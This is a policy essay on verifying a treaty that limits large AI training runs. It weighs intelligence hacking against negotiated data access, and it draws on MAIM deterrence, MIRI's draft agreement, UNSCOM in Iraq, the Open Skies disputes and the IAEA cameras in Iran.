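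The result depends heavily on what the victim loses. If a hacked government lost only 1, two governments that hacked each other would each have a net gain of 1, and neither would want a ban. This is roughly the argument for tolerating intrusion. Reading a job schedule may well do that little harm, but copying a model's weights does a great deal. The same break-in may allow both, and the victim cannot choose which one the hackers do.

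### What could make restraint worthwhile

The two governments would face this choice every year, so each could refrain for as long as the other did. Suppose a hacker has a chance q each year of being caught, after which both sides hack permanently and lose 2 a year. Let δ be how much a government values next year's results compared with this year's. Refraining is at least as good as hacking if

q ≥ (1 − δ) ÷ δ

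A patient government, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, would refrain from hacking if it had at least an 11 percent chance of being caught each year. With a δ of 0.7, the chance would have to be at least 43 percent, and with a δ of 0.5, the government would refrain only if it were certain to be caught. A government that expects the AI race to be over in three years has little reason to be patient.

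The threat to hack back is credible because the victim gains by carrying it out. But a government could also hack back by mistake. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that one side blamed the other for a criminal's attack, two honest governments would go only about 20 years on average before one retaliated.

A treaty could add a penalty for hackers who are caught. If the chance of detection were 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 20, or ten times the net gain from hacking, to deter it. Governments have rarely imposed anything so severe for spying. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Britain now traces most of its nationally significant cyber incidents to hostile governments, so being identified has evidently not stopped them.

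Better defenses make hacking less likely to succeed, while better treaty data reduce what a successful hacker learns. Suppose a successful hack yields information worth 3, half of it about compliance and half about other secrets. The table shows a hacker's expected gain, before costs, if the treaty answered every compliance question, if defenses stopped 40 percent of intrusions, or both.

| | Expected value of hacking | If hacking costs 1 | If hacking costs 0.5 |
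|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.0 | Hack | Hack |
| Better access | 1.5 | Hack | Hack |
| Better defenses | 1.8 | Hack | Hack |
| Both | 0.9 | Refrain | Hack |

Even perfect access would not stop hacking by itself, because the hacker still wants the other secrets. Access and defenses together make hacking unprofitable at a cost of 1, but not at a cost of 0.5.

### The falling price of hacking

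The cost of hacking is falling. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers have combined software meant for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without such tools, the software is faster, searches more thoroughly and learns immediately from its failures. It is also cheap to run on many targets. It can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

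The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are noisy and therefore easy for defenders to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gave a more serious warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw.

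Defenders are using AI too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who says AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers use, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough.

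Breaking into a well-guarded AI laboratory may not have become much easier for a major intelligence service. Such a service already has skilled hackers, and it needs to stay unnoticed for months, which noisy software makes harder. Hacking to find hidden facilities has probably become easier by a wider margin. That search may involve hundreds of chip dealers, builders and utilities, many of them poorly defended, and a service could accept being detected by some of them. Easier hacking may therefore make governments especially reluctant to give up this kind of intrusion, which treaty access replaces least well.

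More attacks by other hackers also make a ban harder to enforce. Martin reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of these tools. Suppose a laboratory discovers 20 intrusions in a year, one of them by the rival government. Its investigators correctly identify the rival's intrusion 90 percent of the time, but also blame the rival for 5 percent of the others. On average, they make 0.9 correct accusations and 0.95 false ones (19 × 0.05). If the number of other intrusions doubles, about two thirds of the accusations will be false. A government would then have to overlook some real violations or punish its rival for someone else's attacks.

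### Hacking as the existing state of affairs

Some strategists think hacking is useful and would not want a treaty to end it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are already close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters any state from trying to dominate the others with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" puts espionage on the lowest step of its ladder of escalation. Next comes covert sabotage, such as hacks that quietly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. According to the paper, spying on most AI companies would take no more than one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone, and because this is so easy, the deterrent should work without long treaty negotiations.

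Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless want more transparency. A state that can threaten sabotage can use the threat to demand inspections, so that governments "need not rely on espionage alone" when deciding whether to attack. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center that serves consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this mutual observation to Open Skies, and also suggest that AI systems could inspect code inside a facility and release only a verdict. These measures would supplement hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt to AI development would last, because each side would fear the other's secret work if there were no verification, and states would break their promises if there were no threat of force.

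Critics question whether such deterrence would be stable. Iskander Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. David Abecassis argues that AI systems could improve themselves within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Others doubt that spies can observe AI progress well enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that bidding for total dominance is the coercive act, that threatening to stop it is self-defense, and that most projections give rivals months or years to respond. They say intelligence agencies "do not need much excuse" to spy on a rival's AI work, since that is their job even when little is at stake. In their view, verification could "eventually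 supplement" espionage and sabotage, but states will not hurry to build it without strong pressure, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to supply.

Hendrycks and colleagues' description of intelligence agencies is hard to dispute, and it suggests that access alone would not end the hacking. But their remedy, MAIM, relies on the threat of sabotage, which deters only while data centers remain vulnerable. It therefore asks governments not to harden them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, even though better defenses were one of the two things that made restraint worthwhile in the example. They also want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Much of the security that stops a criminal group would also hinder a rival's intelligence service, so a government would find it difficult to keep out the first while leaving its laboratories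 open to the second.

### The rules in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an agreement that halts the race outright, but its draft also relies on spying. Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has each party use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law." The parties also promise not to interfere with one another's means when they are used this way, or to deliberately hide things from them.

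The draft's commentary describes national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, so it is unclear whether hacking counts. If hacking is unlawful, as the African Union maintains, the promise of non-interference does not protect it. If it is lawful and counts as a national technical means, a laboratory that removes an intruder might be interfering with verification, and one that encrypts its files might be concealing evidence. Presumably neither government would accept that. The promise works for satellites because a country can leave them alone without lowering its defenses. An AI treaty should therefore state whether the promise covers hacking and make clear that operators may still keep hackers out.

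The draft lets a party with credible information request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the host and the requesting party, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

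A day is enough time to pause a training run, but probably not to remove 10,000 chips past officials searching every truck. The more serious weakness is that each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council. Its first members are the United States and China, and either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft would be stronger if the country under suspicion had no vote.

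MIRI also doubts that remote monitoring would work today, because it thinks current technology probably has flaws that would let chip owners get around it. Until the technology matures, MIRI wants either continuous on-site monitoring or the chips switched off. Under Article XII, a party may use cyber sabotage as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence, and the other parties should not treat this as a provocation. A government that might have to carry out such an attack has a reason to break into the other side's data centers beforehand, which is the behavior most likely to alarm the host.

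### Four ways to combine access and hacking

A treaty could deal with hacking in at least four ways. Each government would both observe and be observed, so it would accept the drawbacks in both columns.

| Design | What the observing party gives up | What the observed party gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Access in return for a ban on intrusion | Hacking, including its use in finding hidden sites | Treaty data, in exchange for a promise it cannot check |
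| Access with intrusion still tolerated | Nothing | Treaty data, and the right to treat hacking as a breach |
| Access first, then challenge inspections | Some secrecy about its suspicions | Treaty data, and the right to keep inspectors out of undeclared sites |
| Visits and satellites only | Hacking, and readings between visits | Privacy inside its buildings |

A complete ban on hacking is the most legitimate option, but it favors whichever government is more willing to break it, because that government can still hack to find hidden facilities after the other has stopped.

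The parties could instead ban intrusion only at declared facilities, where the treaty supplies data. Hackers could keep looking for hidden sites, and a government would have a reason to declare its clusters, since declared clusters would be off limits. The host could also check a narrow ban more easily, because it could concentrate its defenses on a known list of buildings. Hackers would still be tempted by the model weights inside.

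Tolerating intrusion alongside negotiated access is closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues want. Governments would lose no coverage, and hackers could compare the treaty data with the operator's internal records. But the observed party would probably offer less, because it would be handing over data without relief from break-ins. An operator that found an intruder would still have to decide whether to shut down its training run.

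With challenge inspections, a government would check treaty data first and ask to visit the site if it still had doubts. Daley's proposal and MIRI's draft both contain versions of this. The treaty would not have to end hacking or approve of it. If an intelligence service found evidence of a hidden cluster, by hacking or otherwise, its government could lawfully request an inspection, and the inspectors could produce evidence that other governments could see. To get the inspection, however, the government would have to reveal enough to be credible without exposing its source.

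An arrangement without network access would rely on resident inspectors, cameras with local storage, and satellites. The host could disconnect its most sensitive clusters from outside networks, which would also hinder hackers. But inspectors might notice a violation only at their next visit, and people inside a building may see more than a power meter would. The ban on hacking would be as hard to check as in any other design.

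Challenge inspections, combined with a ban on hacking declared facilities, are probably the most workable of these options. Intelligence services wouldn't have to give up spying altogether, which no treaty could verify, but they would have to help the inspectors without taking over the inspections. That arrangement failed badly in Iraq.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and other banned weapons. UNSCOM came to believe that the forces hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so it could not listen in on the concealment effort without also listening in on his security.

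Klevnas, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reproduces a Washington Post account of January 8, 1999. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved a plan for inspectors to carry radio scanners around Iraq. The inspector Scott Ritter had proposed the plan and asked Israeli intelligence for the equipment. The scanners picked up warnings that inspectors were coming and orders to hide material. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States had to decode the recordings, so UNSCOM couldn't use them the same day, but it learned from them how Iraq concealed things.

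The United States took over the operation in the spring of 1998 and installed automatic equipment that sent the intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency. American officials passed material to UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy but withheld some, including anything that might help destabilize Saddam Hussein's government. They supplied only partial transcripts, while Israel had supplied complete ones. The US government said it had shared everything relevant, but UNSCOM could not independently confirm this. The reason for the takeover is disputed. Officials said that carrying the scanners had become too dangerous, while Ritter, in a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, said the United States had pressured the British and Israelis to withdraw.

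Another operation was closer to the misuse of a treaty link. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from cameras at distant Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, cites a later Washington Post report that the American technicians who installed the transmission equipment had hidden antennas in it. The antennas intercepted messages unrelated to banned weapons between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to CBS News, the technicians were intelligence operatives. Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it.

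The revelations of American control over UNSCOM did not cause the breakdown of inspections, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had banned inspections on August 5, 1998, and monitoring on October 31, months before most of the details became public (Arms Control Association). The inspectors left before American and British airstrikes that December. The revelations then supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies, and Russia called for the commission to be abolished. Vest and Madsen (1999) go further and argue that the revelations ultimately destroyed UNSCOM.

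A UN panel still concluded in March 1999 that Iraq needed monitoring that was, if anything, more intrusive than before. But the panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. Ekeus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the Council had dissolved what was arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament (Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

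Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wanted "one-way traffic" in which intelligence services would tell inspectors where to look and expect nothing in return (Powell 2004, *Seeking the Truth*). He thought Iraq had good reason to worry that inspectors might describe ordinary military sites to their governments, which could later bomb those sites.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would give the US and Chinese governments everything it receives, which is the opposite of what Blix advised. The two governments would at least have agreed to this and would get the same material, unlike in Iraq, where one government kept some of it for itself. Other members would have more reason to worry, because inspectors at their data centers would in effect be collecting for two foreign intelligence services. Under a treaty that followed Blix's rule, any government could submit a lead but would get back only a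 finding on whether the site complied.

### The link as a way in

The hidden antennas in Iraq show that monitoring equipment might be used to eavesdrop on its surroundings, and a one-way connection does not remove that risk. A device beside a server rack could record the electromagnetic signals that chips give off, then send the data through its own small transmitter or hide it among the agreed readings.

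The host could put the device in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and place it where the power line enters the building, away from the chips. Taking apart randomly chosen devices before installation would help expose hidden parts. Maintenance needs similar care, because the technicians in Iraq kept coming back to service the equipment. The host's own staff could replace sealed modules while the observing party watched, so no foreign technician would have to touch a cable. Employing neutral technicians, as the UN panel suggested, would help only if their own governments had not recruited them.

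The host could also hack the observing party. A one-way link carries data from the host to the observing party, so a host that tampered with the link could send a file designed to take over the computer that reads it. The host might then learn which readings its rival found suspicious and which facilities the rival planned to check next. Iraq likewise tried to learn of inspections in advance. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices. The observing party should accept only short readings in a fixed format, and open them on a computer not connected to its other systems.

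## Refusal, disputes and withdrawal

A government that gives a rival access to its data centers can later withdraw that access by objecting to a particular session, reporting a technical fault or leaving the treaty. Hackers may also lose access, but their access does not depend on the host's consent.

### Refusing a flight

Under Article VIII of the *Treaty on Open Skies*, the observed party may prohibit a flight that does not comply with the treaty, or one whose crew arrives more than 24 hours late. It must state its reasons at once and send every member a written explanation within seven days. If the observed party asks for a different route and the two sides cannot agree on a plan within eight hours, the observing party may call off the flight, but it must then explain why to the other members. The flight does not count against a quota in either case, so the observed party cannot use up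 the observing party's flights by refusing them.

These rules make a refusal visible but do not settle who is right. Disputes go to the treaty's commission, which decides by consensus under Article X, so a state accused of breaking the treaty can block a decision against itself. Disputes over procedure can also stop the commission from making decisions. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, reports that the commission made none from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece wanted every agenda to mention Cyprus's application to join and Turkey objected.

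Waiting a week for an explanation matters more at an AI facility than at an airfield, where it does little harm. In a week, the cluster of 10,000 chips from the earlier example could do about 6 percent of the computation needed to reach a threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A host that found a new reason to refuse every week could finish a run of that size in about four months.

### Kaliningrad and Georgia

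The Open Skies Treaty worked for years with little controversy. Its members had carried out more than 1,500 flights by 2020, almost a third of them over Russia and Belarus, according to *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020).

In April 2014 a Polish crew flew a zigzag route over Kaliningrad, a small and heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Russia said the flight had disrupted civilian air traffic, and that June it limited each flight over the region to 500 kilometers. It argued that it still accepted as many flights as before and that 500 kilometers was enough to observe Kaliningrad properly. The other members of the Open Skies Treaty replied that the treaty allowed no such limit and that they could now see less of a militarily important area.

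In 2017 the United States responded with its own restrictions, limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight accommodation at two air bases that Russian crews used. According to Jones, the American limits also covered Alaska. Davis recounts in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American observation aircraft. The United States meant its measures to push Russia back into compliance, but their immediate effect was that both countries saw less. Russia allowed a 505-kilometer flight over Kaliningrad in February 2020, but by then the United States had been threatening to leave the treaty for months.

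The dispute over Georgia concerned a rule that flights must stay at least ten kilometers from the border of any state outside the treaty. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. It then applied the rule to its border with them, and in May 2010 it rejected an American-Romanian flight plan on those grounds. The other members still considered both regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so they did not accept that the rule applied.

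In April 2012 Georgia stopped accepting flights with Russian participation. Spitzer points out that the treaty does not provide for suspending it toward a single member. In a 2018 paper also titled *Treaty on Open Skies*, the Georgian analyst Mariam Grigalashvili defends the decision as a lawful response to Russia's breach. For several years the members avoided a confrontation by arranging the quotas so that Russia had no flight over Georgia, but in October 2017 Russia insisted on one. Georgia refused to approve the schedule, and no quota flights took place anywhere in 2018.

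### Why the old quotas did not carry over

Article III seems to cover this situation. If the members cannot agree within three weeks on the quotas of "a particular State Party," that state keeps its quotas from the year before. The members could apparently have reused Russia's 2017 quotas and approved everyone else's flights as usual.

The commission meets in private, so it is not clear why this did not happen. The most likely explanation is that the members approve all the flights together. Grigalashvili writes that they must accept or reject the whole document, and the OSCE, the European security organization that hosts the commission, confirms that the commission must decide on the results of each autumn's negotiations. Georgia could therefore block the entire schedule by withholding its consent. Russia also had little reason to help the rule work. It had no flight over Georgia in 2017,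 so falling back on the old quotas would have given Georgia what it wanted.

Each government blamed the other. Russia's Foreign Ministry, quoted by Interfax (2018), accused Georgia of a "gross, totally unjustifiable breach" and criticized its "protectors." Russia had offered in April 2018 to drop the ten-kilometer restriction, but according to Grigalashvili, the ministry published a defense of it the next day. Georgia feared that if it approved the Russian flight first, Russia would keep the restriction anyway. The deadlock ended that October, when Russia left Georgia out of its requests for 2019.

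Countries with other sources of information suffered least. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* quotes Senator Bob Corker, who said that the United States could live without the data but that 32 other countries did not have the same alternatives. Two states could still agree to flights outside the quotas, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* reports that the United States made one over Ukraine. Because these flights required the observed state's consent, they did not help when a government refused to be observed.

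An AI treaty could avoid such a deadlock by giving each pair of states its own quota, which would renew automatically unless both agreed to change it. A dispute between two members would then not affect other members' sessions.

### Two withdrawals

In September 2019 Russia refused a joint American-Canadian flight over a military exercise. The United States called the refusal a violation. Russia said it had been concerned about flight safety and had offered another time, which the Americans turned down. Both accounts may be accurate, but an exercise lasts only days, so a later flight might have missed it.

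The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of violating the treaty "flagrantly and continuously," and of using it to coerce smaller countries and choose targets in the United States. Russia denied any violation. Its officials complained that the United States had refused to admit a Russian An-30B aircraft in 2015, and that Britain and France had closed their overseas territories to flights. Graef found the complaint about the aircraft surprising because Russia had never used that short-range model over North America and had planned to do so only while its usual aircraft was under repair.

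Jones considers the concerns about Russian compliance real, but says diplomats were making progress on them before the Trump administration took office. Davis's account of the State Department's annual reports is consistent with this. In the public versions, the department expressed serious concerns from 2005 to 2017 but did not formally find Russia in violation until the 2018 report. Jones sees the withdrawal as part of a broader rejection of multilateral agreements.

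Fabian and Horschig (2020), in *Beyond the Open Skies Treaty*, are more sympathetic to the decision. They point to repeated Russian restrictions, including earlier ones over Moscow and Chechnya, and to the cost of replacing old aircraft. They argue that American satellites could collect the same information, though they admit that sharing satellite images with allies is complicated and that satellites cannot build trust. For AI, satellites would be a much poorer substitute.

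After the United States withdrew, Russia demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass it images of Russia. Graef had argued earlier that such a promise would be politically useful but impossible to verify, and that Russia cared more about its status than about secrecy, since American satellites already took pictures at least as good. On December 22, 2020, Russia gave the other members until January 1 to accept its terms in legally binding form. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Jones suspects Russia may have wanted to divide the allies from the United States, or to regain its flights over American territory.

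Russia gave formal notice in June 2021 that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, and it left on December 18. But access had effectively ended earlier. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that in late 2020 Russia stopped making flights and introduced Covid-19 quarantine rules so strict that foreign crews could hardly fly theirs. Other countries had quarantine rules too, so it was hard to prove that Russia was using its rules to refuse access.

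Leaving a treaty is much easier than returning to it. The Trump administration began withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the 120 days' warning that Congress had required. Rejoining would probably have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Biden administration told Russia in May 2021 that it would not rejoin, and the US Air Force was by then retiring its observation aircraft.

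The Open Skies Treaty remains in force in 2026, and OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* still lists 32 members. But members can no longer use it to fly over Russia or the United States, the two countries it was mainly designed to reassure about each other.

### The cameras in Iran

The IAEA's experience in Iran is closer to remote monitoring, because its cameras stayed inside Iranian facilities. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, they recorded activities including work in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran let the cameras keep running but began withholding the recordings, saying it would hand them over if American sanctions ended.

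At first the IAEA could still hope to recover everything. But in June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran took down the four cameras there, and inspectors later found that the recordings from one of them were missing. Iranian officials suggested the saboteurs might have used the cameras, but the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected this. Iran did not agree to let the IAEA install new cameras there until December. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticized Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras from its facilities. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the damage might be beyond repair.

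The agency was losing continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record, starting from a reliable count, of how many items exist and where they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors count 10,000 centrifuges, and the cameras then stop recording for a year at a factory that can make 300 a month. When the inspectors return, Iran shows them 11,000. It may have made 1,000 new machines, or made 3,600 and hidden 2,600. New cameras cannot show which is true, because they record only what happens after they are installed. The factory's own records might help, but Iran would have had a year to alter them. The IAEA has since concluded that it cannot restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production.

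Even without the cameras, Iran's basic agreement with the IAEA still let inspectors visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. This access ended in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the plants. In July Iran suspended cooperation by law, and the inspectors left the country. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the Cairo agreement over in November. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the bombed enrichment plants. The IAEA could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade.

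### When an AI link goes dark

A remote link to an AI facility can fail in two ways. If the cable breaks but the sealed meter keeps recording, as the Iranian cameras did in 2021, the observing party can get the readings later. If the meter stops, nobody can recreate what it would have measured.

The observing party can then only calculate the worst case. In 60 days without readings, the cluster of 10,000 chips could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. The operator may say that the chips were serving customers, and its billing records may support this, but it has had time to prepare them. A simultaneous outage at many sites is far worse, because 40 such clusters would cross the threshold in three days if they could work together efficiently.

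Most outages will probably be innocent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a government is about to start a forbidden run. If so, it has a 50 percent chance of cutting a link that month, while an honest government has a 5 percent chance of a long outage. After a long outage, the chance that the government is cheating rises to about 34 percent:

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

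That is enough to justify an inspection, but not to accuse anyone.

The treaty therefore has to set how long an outage may last before inspectors come. The table assumes 40 sites, each with four innocent outages a year. These outages last six hours on average, and long ones are much rarer than short ones.

| Length that triggers an inspection | Inspections caused by innocent outages | Share of a threshold-sized run possible by then |
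|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 22 a year | 0.4% |
| 24 hours | 3 a year | 0.9% |
| 48 hours | 1 in 19 years | 1.7% |

For this cluster, a limit of 24 or 48 hours seems reasonable. But a cluster of 500,000 chips could do 86 percent of the run in 48 hours, so larger sites would need shorter limits and more reliable equipment. The treaty would also have to cap total outage hours per year. Otherwise, an operator could pause its secret run whenever an outage neared the limit and resume it during the next one.

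### Partial refusals and contested sites

A government that wants to hide something could keep accepting sessions but make them less useful, instead of cutting the link, as Russia did with observation flights over Kaliningrad. It might send daily averages instead of hourly ones, on the grounds that frequent readings strain its equipment, or bar foreign observers from watching the repair of a broken meter because of a security alert. Some of these reasons would be genuine. The treaty could set a minimum standard for each reading and require a host that falls short to prove its reason to a technical panel within a few days. The panel should decide by majority vote, because the host could block a decision under a consensus rule.

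If the host refuses access, the observing party will be tempted to respond by restricting its own data, much as Washington limited Russia's Open Skies flights over Hawaii. This puts some pressure on the host but gives it a better excuse to withhold more. Extra sessions at the host's other sites would at least make up for some of the lost information.

Cloud computing would create its own version of the Georgia problem. A data center might stand in Malaysia, belong to an American company and train models for a Chinese laboratory, and each of the three governments could say that another was responsible for granting access. Open Skies had a fairly clear rule for American military bases in Europe. Jones explains that they were open to observation because the treaty opened all of a member's territory. An AI treaty could similarly hold the host country responsible, whoever owns or rents the chips.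 That works only if the host country has joined, so members might also have to forbid their companies to train large models in non-member countries.

Jones proposes that, under Open Skies, a neutral country such as Sweden could fly over territory claimed by two governments and share the images with both, on the understanding that this would not affect either claim. Technicians from a neutral country could also read the meters in a data center in disputed territory. But governments that use access to advance a territorial claim may not want a neutral solution.

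### Six months' notice

Article XV of the Open Skies Treaty requires a state to give at least six months' notice before it leaves. The next table compares this notice period with the time clusters of different sizes would need to cross the threshold, if their chips ran as in the earlier example.

| Chips | Time to cross the threshold | Share of the notice period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 63% |
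| 100,000 | 12 days | 6% |
| 500,000 | 56 hours | 1% |

If the link keeps working throughout the notice period, the leaving state cannot easily use these clusters for a secret run until the period ends. But it can spend the six months collecting chips, preparing data and testing its software on small runs, then start the large run the day after it leaves. If it cuts the link on the day it gives notice, even the smallest cluster has time to finish the run before the withdrawal takes effect. Cutting the link then would break the treaty, but the other side would know only that the data had stopped.

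A state that had given up hacking would then have few other sources of information. Its hackers would probably have lost their old access, and its insiders might have changed jobs. If its intelligence service needed a year to get back into a well-defended laboratory and started on the day it received notice, it would see nothing from inside for six months after the treaty ended, or for a full year if the host had cut the link at once. Six months is long enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips to cross the threshold about 15 times.

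During the year without Open Skies flights, members held training flights to keep their crews in practice. Hackers can also practice on their own government's networks, but this does not give them access to foreign ones. Tolerated hacking has an advantage here, because hackers already inside a laboratory's network might keep their access after a treaty link stopped working. If a ban on hacking covered only declared facilities, an intelligence service would keep its skills, but it would still have to regain access to the facilities whose links had failed.

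### Terms that might help

An outage longer than the agreed limit could automatically trigger an inspection. If a vote were required, the host might be able to block it, as with challenge inspections under MIRI's draft agreement. The inspectors would repair the meter, collect any stored readings and count the chips. They could not reconstruct the work that went unrecorded, but they could keep the gap in the record short.

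Stored data would be more useful if some of it left the country. After September 2021 the Iranian recordings stayed in Iran under joint seals, so the IAEA could not watch them without Iran's agreement. An AI facility could send a daily hash of its records abroad so that later changes could be detected. It could also deposit an encrypted copy with a neutral country, which would receive the key if the link stayed down too long. The host would have to trust that country not to release the key early.

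A stricter rule would require operators to switch off any large cluster that cannot be observed. The other side could check this without the host's help, because satellites could show whether the building had gone cold. The operator would also have a strong reason to repair the link quickly, because at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would lose $480,000 a day on a cluster of 10,000 chips. But governments might refuse to apply the rule to military clusters or to services that hospitals depend on. Someone could also shut down a rival's laboratory just by damaging its meter.

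The treaty could also release the observing party from its promise not to hack a site if the site's link had been down for, say, two weeks. The promise would apply again once inspectors had reconnected the link. This would make a cutoff less attractive to the host, but the hackers might still need months to get in. It would also give a government that wanted to resume hacking a reason to sabotage the link. To discourage this, the release could apply only if the host had also refused an inspection. An honest host whose equipment had failed could then keep its protection by letting the inspectors in.
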